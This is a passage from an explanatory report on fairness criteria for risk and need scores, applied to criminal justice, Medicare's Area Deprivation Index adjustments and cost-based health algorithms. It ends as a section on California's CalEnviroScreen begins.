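3. Dividing the result by the *N* × (1 − *p*) members of the negative class gives the FPR.

Putting these together, *N* cancels:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but a different *p*, their FPRs have to differ. (The exception is a classifier whose positive labels are always right. Its FPR is zero in every group.)

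In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the first factor is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. The middle factor is 0.85 times as large, and the last is 1.38 times as large because the score flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Multiplying the three gives 1.91, the ratio between the two groups' FPRs. The difference in base rates is the largest component of the gap, but not the only one.

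Chouldechova also calculated that if precision stayed equal, Black defendants' FNR would have to rise from 28% to around 70% for their FPR to match that of white defendants. The alternative is to give up equal precision, for example by using different cut-offs for the two groups, which Chouldechova thinks may be better in some cases.

The same identity applies to deprived areas. Suppose that "not deprived" is the positive class, as in the English study, so that the FPR is the miss rate. An index has a precision of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in two regions of 1,000 areas each:

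| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that are not deprived | 700 | 200 |
| of which labelled not deprived | 630 | 180 |
| Deprived areas | 300 | 800 |
| of which labelled not deprived (missed) | 70 | 20 |
| Precision | 630 of 700 = 90% | 180 of 200 = 90% |
| FNR | 70 of 700 = 10% | 20 of 200 = 10% |
| FPR (miss rate) | 70 of 300 = 23.3% | 20 of 800 = 2.5% |

A label of "not deprived" is equally likely to be correct in both regions, but a deprived area in region A is nine times as likely to miss out on resources as one in the other region.

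The identity also helps interpret the English results. Yuan and colleagues reported a miss rate about 14 times as high in areas with the fewest minority residents as in the 60–80% band. The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) is about 13 times as high in the areas with the fewest minority residents, so equal precision and equal FNRs would have produced a gap of roughly that size.

Equal precision and FNRs would give the 20–40% band a miss rate of about 3%, but the reported rate is 7.1%. Even if the model had correctly labelled every non-deprived area in that band, about 17% of its "not deprived" labels there would have been wrong. For the same share to be wrong in the lowest band, the model would have had to mislabel more than half of the non-deprived areas there. So the model's "not deprived" labels were probably less reliable in the 20–40% band than in the lowest band, although the 20–40% band had a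 lower miss rate.

### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns labels, which depend on a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
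- **Balance for the positive class:** truly positive people have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** truly negative people have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together in only two cases: when prediction is perfect, or when the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Write *a* for the average score of the truly positive and *b* for that of the truly negative. Then

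*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p*

which rearranges to

*b* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

The balance conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, this is possible only with perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If *p* is the same, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but the scores then don't distinguish between people.

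Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. They do not say which condition to give up.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Many researchers concluded that almost every risk score must be unfair in some way. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) disagrees in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*. He argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, so failing to achieve them does not create a dilemma.

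Long's main example is a teacher who marks 30 papers from each of two classes. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly, so a B is right 80% of the time in both classes. If a B counts as a positive, the FPR is the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, which is 2 of 20 (10%) in the first class and 4 of 10 (40%) in the second.

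A student in the second class who deserved an A and got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks the student cannot also complain of unfair treatment as a member of that class. The teacher would have marked the same paper the same way in the first class, so the student has no reason to wish to have been in it.

Long then changes the example so that the teacher marks the first class more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly. The first class's FPR is now 15%, still far below the second class's 40%, but it is the first class that has a grievance.

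The argument depends on the student's paper, and the teacher's ability to judge it, being the same in either class. But officials may be able to judge need better in one group than in another. Suppose they have detailed records on urban households but know only the district average for rural ones. Scores could be calibrated for both groups, but a poor rural household in a well-off district would have good reason to wish it lived in town. Long allows for this kind of complaint, holding that calibration is necessary for fairness when the harms of errors are the same for everyone, but not sufficient, and that people can object to a procedure that is less accurate than it needs to be.

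Long's other main argument is that equal FPRs can require something plainly undesirable. If officials used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, the scores and error rates would stay the same, but a false positive would be someone who gets money without being at risk. To equalise the FPRs, officials would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants. ProPublica's figures imply that if they only raised the bar, about 384 of the 805 Black false positives would lose the payment. Some of the 1,369 Black defendants who did reoffend would lose it too, because officials cannot tell the two groups apart in advance.

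Equalising miss rates in a benefit programme instead would also mean paying fewer Black defendants or more white ones, because the miss rate in this example is the FNR, which is 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white ones.

Long accepts different cut-offs for different groups if errors do more harm in one group than in another. For instance, pre-trial detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for detaining those defendants. But this argument depends on how much harm an error does, and would apply even if both groups had the same base rate.

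### What false positive rates measure

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics. They start from the distribution of risk in each group, meaning how many people have a 5% chance of reoffending, how many have a 10% chance, and so on. That distribution and the cut-off determine the group's FPR. Two groups can therefore face the same cut-off and have different FPRs because a larger share of one group is above it.

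They argue that fairness depends on whether officials hold everyone to the same standard at the cut-off. An FPR also counts people far from the cut-off, about whom there was never any doubt. This problem is called infra-marginality. The effect of severity on miss rates in the English data is an example.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use the risk of violent crime to show how equalising false positive rates can cause harm. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy is to detain anyone whose risk is above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in their paper swaps these two figures, but the discussion after it makes the correct order clear.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed, while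 a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. The stricter standard would harm white defendants, and the more lenient one would harm Black communities if the victims of violent crime mostly come from the offender's own community.

A high FPR does not always identify a group whose members the model predicts poorly, so parity may not encourage developers to collect better data on such groups, as Hardt and colleagues suggested it would. In the Broward data, prediction was slightly better for Black defendants, even though their FPR was higher. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

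A developer can even lower an FPR by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel combined low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. As the scores moved towards the overall average, fewer people remained above the 25% cut-off, and the FPR fell. By the time it matched the FPR for white defendants, the AUC had fallen to 0.57, and the Black defendants still facing detention were there through bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest.

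The same trick could make an aid programme look better or worse. If officials ignored all their data on region B above and gave every area there the average probability of 80%, the miss rate would fall to zero at any cut-off below 80%. In region A, where 30% of areas are deprived, giving every area the average probability would raise the miss rate to 100% at a cut-off of 50%.

An FPR can also change even if nobody is treated differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that courts release these defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The FPR for Black defendants falls because more of them do not reoffend, while the number of non-reoffenders in jail stays the same. Yet the policy has arguably hurt Black people. Similarly, if 100 more areas in region A became so poor that any index would recognise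 them, the index's miss rate there would fall from 23.3% to 17.5%, even though it would still miss the same 70 areas.

### Coins in two rooms

Unequal base rates contribute to all these conflicts, but Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs a case against requiring equal error rates even when base rates are equal.

Each person in Hedden's example gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads, the positive class, if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions.

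| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in room B, whose coins are simply closer to fifty-fifty. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups, so Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

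Equal precision is one of those ten, so the example undermines Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's criticism. Showing that a score is calibrated requires comparing reoffending rates at each level of the score, not only above and below a cut-off.

Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from rooms. Race affects people's lives and opportunities, and therefore the traits that a score uses. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò and colleagues, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The rooms example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are *always* unfair, but it does not show how often they are unfair in practice. Hedden accepts that they may be evidence of a problem.

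### What unequal error rates can reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives such evidence more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Precision helps a judge decide what to believe about someone with a high score. Error rates are more relevant to how people should be treated, which is usually what fairness is about.

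Hellman defends the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a measure. For COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool erred more towards false alarms with Black defendants and more towards missed reoffenders with white ones. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, without claiming that the difference is unfair in itself.

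Hedden's coins also have unequal ratios (3 in room A and 1 in room B), but this does not refute Hellman, who treats the ratio only as a warning sign. They disagree mainly about how strong a warning it is. Since the ratio depends on base rates and on how clear-cut the cases are, a difference between groups alone seems to be weak evidence of unfairness. It is stronger evidence if the groups are similar in both respects.

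Biased data are a serious concern with COMPAS because the data record arrests, not crimes. Hellman describes a US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law by citing higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men and "chivalrously escorted home" the women. If police are likewise quicker to arrest Black offenders, a score can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes. Long agrees that this would be unfair, but because the score would be miscalibrated for crime, which is what judges care about. The remedy would be to correct the measure, which is not the same as equalising FPRs.

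Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helps explain differences in reoffending rates, but they deny that this makes estimates of current risk inaccurate or unfair. Hellman answers that the state can still compound the injustice by acting on those estimates. The two views are compatible because one is about the prediction and the other is about its use. A court could trust a score and still decide that it should not detain people on the basis of disadvantages the state helped create.

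Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, and a model that doesn't use race cannot account for that difference.

Long also gives three indirect reasons to watch the FPR. A community where officials needlessly detain a large share of people may suffer more than the sum of the individual harms. A gap in FPR between groups can be a sign of miscalibration or underlying inequality. People who hear about a group's high FPR may also draw harmful conclusions about that group.

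Calibration also has critics. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition, Spanning, that keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equalised odds in some non-trivial cases. The economist Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, would rather judge automated decisions by how they change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. That standard suits aid well, since aid is meant to change that distribution.

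### From punishment to aid

The identity and the impossibility results apply unchanged to aid because they are arithmetic. The argument that error rates depend on the distribution of risk also applies, with need in place of risk.

But equalising error rates tends to have opposite effects in detention and aid. A disadvantaged group with a high base rate of rearrest usually has a high FPR, so equalising FPRs means detaining fewer of its members. A group with a high base rate of need usually has a low miss rate, so equalising miss rates moves help away from it. In the two-region example, the index misses 70 deprived areas in region A, where deprivation is less common, and 20 in region B. If the ministry equalised the miss rates and still missed 90 areas in total, it would miss about 25 in region A and 65 in region B. Long's cash example is therefore a better guide to aid than the original dispute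 about detention.

This does not happen if the disadvantaged group has the higher miss rate, which can occur when officials have worse data about it. Parity would then direct more help to that group, though improving the data would usually be a better solution.

The objection about biased records also applies to algorithms that allocate resources. When poor residents do not claim benefits, their group looks less needy than it is, much as too many arrests make a group look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a group has 100 deprived areas, but the records show only 80 of them as deprived because of unclaimed benefits. An index identifies 72 of those 80, so its measured miss rate is 10%. If it labels the other 20 "not deprived", as the records do, its true miss rate is 28%. An audit that used the same records would not detect the difference, and if claims were lower in one group than another,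 it could show equal miss rates when the true rates were unequal.

The argument that base rates result from injustice changes more when the decision is about aid instead of detention. Detaining people because of risks that discrimination helped to create adds to their disadvantage, whereas sending money to places that discrimination made poor reduces it. A high base rate of need is therefore a reason to give a group more, and an official who adjusted that rate downwards to equalise error rates would leave more of the disadvantage in place.

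Needless detention harms people and arguably violates their rights. Missing a needy area does not take away anything it already had, although it may break a promise if the law guarantees help to everyone in need. Without such a guarantee, the case against a miss rests more on the harm it does. Long's reasoning about harm then supports a lower threshold for giving help to groups in which a miss does more damage, such as areas with no other source of help. This is hard to apply when a programme has a fixed number of slots, because lowering the threshold for one group means raising it for another.

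Long's point about communities also applies to aid. If a programme misses most of the needy neighbourhoods in one district, local charities and councils may have to support all of them at once, and people there have fewer funded services nearby. The same number of misses spread across the country would probably do less harm. An audit could look for such clusters by reporting the miss rate and the number of missed areas in each district.

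## Health care in the United States: cost and house prices as stand-ins for need

In American health care, the value of the homes in an area and the cost of treating a patient often stand in for need. Both figures are easy to obtain but can be badly misleading. A neighbourhood can be poor even if its few owner-occupied homes are expensive, and a patient can be very sick even if insurers spend little on their care.

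In 2023 and 2024, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, adjusted some payments using an index that depended mostly on home values. The Bronx, the poorest borough of New York City, scored as less deprived than most of the country. When the index is used to identify deprived areas, poor neighbourhoods with low scores are false negatives.

### How Medicare pays for deprivation

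The payments are part of ACO REACH, a Medicare payment model that began in January 2023 and ends on 31 December 2026. An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of doctors and other providers who take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets each ACO a benchmark, which is roughly what CMS expects the patients' care to cost. The ACO keeps some or all of the savings if care costs less than the benchmark, and covers some or all of the loss if it costs more.

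Benchmarks depend partly on past spending, which is a problem in places where people have had little care. An ACO that took on patients there would get a low benchmark, and so would have a reason to stay away. CMS's *ACO REACH Model PY2025 Financial Operating Guide* describes an adjustment meant to counter this. Each patient gets a score, which is the deprivation rank of their neighbourhood (from 1 to 100) plus 50 points if they have a low income. Patients count as having a low income if they are also on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer people, or if they qualify for a subsidy for prescription drugs. CMS then ranks all the patients in the model by score and changes the benchmarks as follows:

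| Patient's position in the ranking | Change per month | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived 10% | +$30 | +$360 |
| Next 10% | +$20 | +$240 |
| Next 10% | +$10 | +$120 |
| Middle 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Least deprived 30% | −$10 | −$120 |

These 2025 amounts average an extra $3 per patient per month, and in the guide's worked example they add only 0.25% to a benchmark of $39.4 million. But they can matter to an ACO whose patients mostly live in one kind of neighbourhood. If 1,000 patients moved from the bottom group to the top one, their ACO's benchmark would rise by $480,000 a year. The ACO could then spend more on care before it made a loss, although it wouldn't have to.

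An ACO in a poor area with a low index score can lose money as well as miss out on extra payments. The original adjustment deducted $6 a month for each patient in the less deprived half of the ranking, according to *Alternative Payment Models and Diabetes Outcomes*.

### Why home values dominated the index

For the first two years, the neighbourhood rank came from the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which the University of Wisconsin publishes in its Neighborhood Atlas. The ADI ranks census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, from 1 (least deprived) to 100 (most deprived). Thirteen of its 17 inputs are shares or ratios: family poverty, the share of people below 150% of the poverty line, income disparity, unemployment, white-collar work, two measures of schooling, single parenthood, overcrowding, home ownership, and the lack of a car, a telephone or plumbing. The other four are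 in dollars: median household income, home value, rent and mortgage payment.

The researcher Gopal Singh chose these inputs in 2003 and weighted them using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that looks for patterns shared by many variables. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, infers from the size of the weights that Singh first standardised the inputs to put them on a common scale. The Neighborhood Atlas applied the same weights to the raw figures.

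Suppose an index gives equal weight to the poverty rate and the median home value. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points for poverty and $200,000 for home value. In one area, poverty is 10 points above average and homes are worth $200,000 more than average.

- **Standardised:** poverty adds 1 to the area's score and home value subtracts 1. They cancel, so the area has average deprivation.
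- **Not standardised:** poverty adds 10 and home value subtracts 200,000. The score is 199,990 below average, so the area looks very well off.

If an index does not standardise its variables, a one-percentage-point change in poverty affects the score no more than a one-dollar change in home value. The real index records poverty as a fraction, which makes its effect even smaller. Under the index's weights, a rise in family poverty from 0% to 100% would have the same effect on an area's score as a $1.42 fall in its median home value.

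Petterson rebuilt the index from census survey data and reproduced the published ranks almost exactly. The table shows how much each input contributes for an imaginary area at the 85th percentile of deprivation on all 17:

| Input | Value | Share of the score, not standardised | Share of the score, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| Median household income | $36,854 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
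| Median mortgage payment | $985 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Median rent | $692 | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Other 13 inputs combined | | under 0.01% | about 75% |

Petterson also calculated an index from home value and income alone. Its ranks were within one percentile of the published ranks for all but one of 236,136 block groups. Home value affects the ranking more than income does because its dollar amounts vary much more from place to place. The English index avoids this problem by putting all its ranks on a common scale before combining them.

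### Poor neighbourhoods with expensive homes

In a 2023 study of New York State, Edward Hannan and colleagues at the University at Albany found a 98% correlation between an area's ADI rank and its median home value. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* (2023) reports that areas in and around New York City had high poverty, high unemployment and low education, yet the index rated them as barely deprived. Hannan and colleagues found similar patterns in California and Vermont. They called the problems "not fatal flaws" because researchers could correct them.

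They also doubt that home value is a good measure of deprivation even with the right weight. A $200,000 home means something different in New York City than in the rural north of the state, and rising prices do not make people feel richer if work or family prevents them from moving.

Another difficulty is that the census survey records home values only for owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive homes can make a neighbourhood of poor tenants look prosperous. In the tenth of block groups with the lowest home ownership, fewer than 23% of households own their home. Petterson found that the average poverty rate in these places is 21%, but the average median home value is about $350,000, compared with $291,000 nationally. The estimates are also very imprecise, with an average margin of error of about $105,000.

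When Robst, Cogburn and colleagues corrected the index in *The development of the Community Deprivation Index* (2024), 43 block groups rose by more than 90 points out of 100. In these places, nearly every input other than home values and mortgages pointed to high deprivation. Their median home values were above $1 million, but owners occupied only 1.5% of the housing.

### The revised index and what it moves

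CMS funded the study by Robst and colleagues, who work at RTI International, the research institute that prepared the payment guide for CMS. Their Community Deprivation Index (CDI) standardises every input and applies shrinkage based on averages for the surrounding census tract. It also uses new weights based on recent data, adds an input for people without health insurance, and replaces the telephone measure with one for high-speed internet.

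The new index changed the average rank of some places enormously:

| Place | ADI | CDI |
|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | 27 | 77 |
| Brooklyn | 9 | 50 |
| Washington, DC: poorest tenth of block groups by income | 35 | 90 |
| Washington, DC: richest tenth | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The effects extended beyond a few cities. Standardising the inputs and updating the data moved 70.4% of all block groups to a different decile, and shrinkage then moved 23.5%. Neighbourhood designations in California also shift with modelling choices, but those choices are more a matter of judgement, whereas adding dollars to fractions is a mistake.

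To estimate how the change affects payments, Robst and colleagues compared the most deprived 30% of block groups on each index, because the extra payments go to roughly the top 30% of patients. Of the block groups in the ADI's most deprived 30%, 71.1% were also in the CDI's. Since the two sets are about the same size, the ADI missed about 29% of the most deprived block groups if we take the CDI as the truth.

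Some of these misses were severe. Of the areas the ADI ranked in the least deprived 30%, 7.2% were in the most deprived 30% on the CDI. At the 2025 rates, an ACO would lose $120 a year for a patient in the least deprived group, when it should have gained between $120 and $360. These figures are a rough guide to actual payments, because the adjustment ranks patients instead of areas and gives extra points for low income.

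Petterson's results suggest that the miss rate is higher when the cut-off is stricter. The Medicare Shared Savings Program, a larger scheme for ACOs, used the 85th percentile of the ADI as one way to decide which patients attracted extra advance payments. Of the block groups above that cut-off on a standardised version of the index, 46% fell below it on the published ADI. In Connecticut, 88% did (259 of 295). Only 1.5% of California's block groups qualified on the published index, compared with 16.0% on the standardised one.

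States with cheap housing benefited from the error. In Kansas, 30% of block groups qualified on the published ADI, but only 13.2% did on the standardised version. The error therefore caused too many block groups to qualify in some states and too few in others.

### How the index's authors replied

The index's developers at Wisconsin defended it in July 2023. *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, a page from their Center for Health Disparities Research, cites nearly 1,500 independent publications that link the ADI to health outcomes. The developers dismissed the critics' statements as opinions that offered no well-validated alternative. Petterson answers that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation, including the plain poverty rate, is associated with health, so these associations do not show that the ADI combines its inputs correctly.

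Both sides can find support in the tests that Robst and colleagues ran on the two indices. A correlation further from zero means a closer relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with ADI | Correlation with CDI |
|---|---|---|
| Social Vulnerability Index | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Share of people on Medicaid | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Emergency visits by Medicare patients | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Preventable hospital stays | 0.42 | 0.44 |
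| Life expectancy | −0.65 | −0.67 |

The CDI tracks other measures of deprivation much better than the ADI does, but this is partly because some of them use similar census data. It tracks life expectancy and preventable hospital stays only very slightly better. The ADI is therefore related to health across the country as a whole, as its developers say.

But an index can have a respectable national correlation and still be badly wrong about the places a particular ACO serves. Robst and colleagues cite earlier research in which the ADI did not meaningfully track life expectancy within New York City, San Francisco or Washington. The Regional Plan Association, a planning organisation, reports that life expectancy is 78 years in the Bronx, the joint lowest of the 31 counties in the New York region, and 83.7 years in neighbouring Manhattan, the highest.

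For 2024, CMS tried to help places with high housing costs by blending each area's national ADI rank with its rank within its own state. Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues (2024) examined the effect in *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities*. About a quarter of block groups changed payment level, as AJMC's *CMMI's Latest Payment Models Address Health Disparities, but Challenges Remain* reports. The share that lost was 74% in Puerto Rico, 60% in Mississippi and 54% in West Virginia, while the share that gained was 45% in California and 38% in Massachusetts. Powell and colleagues warned CMS not to base national policy on particular cities.

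This is a strong objection to the 2024 blend. Ranking areas within states treats the poorest neighbourhoods in a rich state like the poorest in Mississippi, even if people in Mississippi are much worse off. It also doesn't fix the original fault, because ranks within New York State still depended almost entirely on home values.

The objection is weaker against the CDI, which ranks every area on one national scale, but some areas still have to fall for others to rise. Robst and colleagues expect the areas that fall to be places with cheap homes but few other signs of deprivation, and argue that poor rural areas should not lose systematically. A breakdown of gains and losses by state and by urban or rural location would test this.

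### What Medicare uses now

CMS adopted the CDI for 2025 and presumably still uses it, since its *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* lists no change to the deprivation index. The *ACO Comparison Chart* (2026) from NAACOS, an association of ACOs, also still lists the adjustment, along with 74 participating organisations.

ACO REACH closes at the end of December 2026, and its successor, a ten-year model called LEAD, starts the next day. The NAACOS chart lists no adjustment for deprivation among the LEAD policies announced by March 2026. The Shared Savings Program still adjusts some benchmarks, but it uses the share of patients on Medicaid or the drug subsidy instead of an area index. This avoids the problem with home values but misses poor people who have not enrolled in either programme.

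LEAD may also bring back the problem that the adjustment was meant to solve. According to NAACOS, LEAD will at first base its benchmarks only on past costs, apart from certain adjustments and an extra payment for ACOs with high spending. If Medicare has spent too little on a group of patients, a benchmark based on that spending will also be too low.

### When cost stands in for sickness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed how much harm this assumption can do in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

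The researchers had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

As a prediction of cost, the score was fair by the standard of calibration, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure, among other problems, than white patients with the same score.

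Care for Black patients costs about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. The algorithm correctly predicted that these patients would cost less, and the hospital then treated low cost as a sign of good health.

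To estimate how many Black patients the score missed, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. By that standard, the original score had found only 38% of the Black patients who belonged in the programme, a miss rate of 62%. (The positive class here is "needs the programme", so the misses are false negatives.)

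Changing the outcome that the model predicted removed much of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

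Cost would be a reasonable label if the only aim were to find patients who will be expensive. The hospital's aim was to help people with complex health needs. The number of conditions is a better guide to those needs, but it also misses people who get too little care, because doctors have to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records.

Medicare faces the same choice of what to predict. The guide for ACO REACH defines risk adjustment as a prediction of spending from patients' characteristics and diagnoses. NAACOS reports that LEAD will test an AI-based version of risk adjustment in 2028, begin to use it in 2029 and rely on it fully for most patients from 2031. If that version also learns from past spending, making it more accurate could lead it to reproduce the low spending on underserved patients more closely.

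### Equal error rates on a faulty label

Like an audit that relies on benefit claims, an audit that measures need by cost does not count the needy people whom its records leave out. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients. In group A, 90 of them have high costs, but in group B only 60 do, because the others get too little care. A model finds 90% of the high-cost patients in each group and selects nobody else.

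| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 100 |
| Sick patients with high costs | 90 | 60 |
| Patients the model selects | 81 | 54 |
| Miss rate measured against cost | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| True miss rate | 19 of 100 (19%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

If all high-cost patients are sick, the model has no false positives, whether need is defined by cost or by sickness. It fully satisfies equalised odds when measured against cost, but it misses nearly half the sick patients in group B and fewer than a fifth of those in group A.

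The general relationship is simple. Let *r* be the share of needy people whom the label records as needy, *m* the miss rate measured against the label, and *f* the share of the unrecorded needy whom the model selects anyway. Then

true miss rate = 1 − *r* × (1 − *m*) − (1 − *r*) × *f*

In the example *f* is zero, so group B's true miss rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. Making *m* equal across groups does not make the true miss rates equal if *r* or *f* differs. An auditor therefore needs evidence of need that does not depend on past treatment, such as health checks on a random sample of people.

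The ADI could mislead an auditor in the same way. A model trained to predict ADI ranks could have equal error rates in urban and rural areas and still miss the poor parts of the Bronx, because the index ranks them as barely deprived.

### People who are missing from the data

Equal error rates can also mislead if the labels are correct but some people are missing from the records. Kallus and Zhou (2018) use loans to study this problem in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. Lenders have repayment records only for people whom an earlier lender approved, but they apply a model trained on those people to every applicant. Kallus and Zhou use equal opportunity as the test of fairness, with "would repay" as the positive class.

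Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants who would repay, 50 with strong applications and 50 with average ones. Past lenders approved all 100 in group A. They were more suspicious of group B, and approved the 50 strong applicants but only 10 of the average ones. The records for group B therefore contain 60 people who would repay, most of them with strong applications.

A new lender sets a cut-off for each group so that, in the records, half of those who would repay get a loan. In group A, this means approving the 50 strong applicants. In group B, half of 60 is 30, so the lender needs a higher cut-off that only 30 of the 50 strong applicants pass. The approval rate in the records is 50% for both groups, but among everyone who would repay, it is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

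Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains after such a correction. They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, the "corrected" cut-off for the disadvantaged group was always higher than the one based on full data. They found a similar problem in data on police stops in New York City. If researchers have information on the whole population, they can reduce the problem by giving more weight to records of the kinds of people who are under-represented.

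Their proof is about missing records, so it does not apply directly to the wrong labels in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. But health data can have both problems. That study covered people who already had a primary care doctor, so even a perfect measure of their health would have missed sick people without a doctor.

ACO REACH has a similar gap. CMS assigns patients to an ACO if its doctors provided most of their recent primary care, or if they have named one of those doctors as their main source of care. A poor person who never sees a doctor adds nothing to any ACO's benchmark, even if the index ranks their neighbourhood accurately.

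## California: which neighbourhoods count as disadvantaged

California ranks its neighbourhoods with CalEnviroScreen, which combines measures of local pollution with residents' health and poverty. The top quarter count as "disadvantaged communities", and the law reserves at least 25% of the state's carbon auction money for them. CalEnviroScreen standardises its inputs, which avoids the error in the Medicare index, but an audit found that other reasonable formulas would change the designation of many neighbourhoods.

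### How the score works

The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) released the first version in 2013 and the fifth in July 2026. The tool scores census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. For each of 23 indicators, OEHHA gives a tract a percentile, which is the share of tracts with lower values. It then averages the percentiles within four groups. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, illustrate the method with a tract in Parlier, a town near Fresno:

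| Group | Examples of indicators | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
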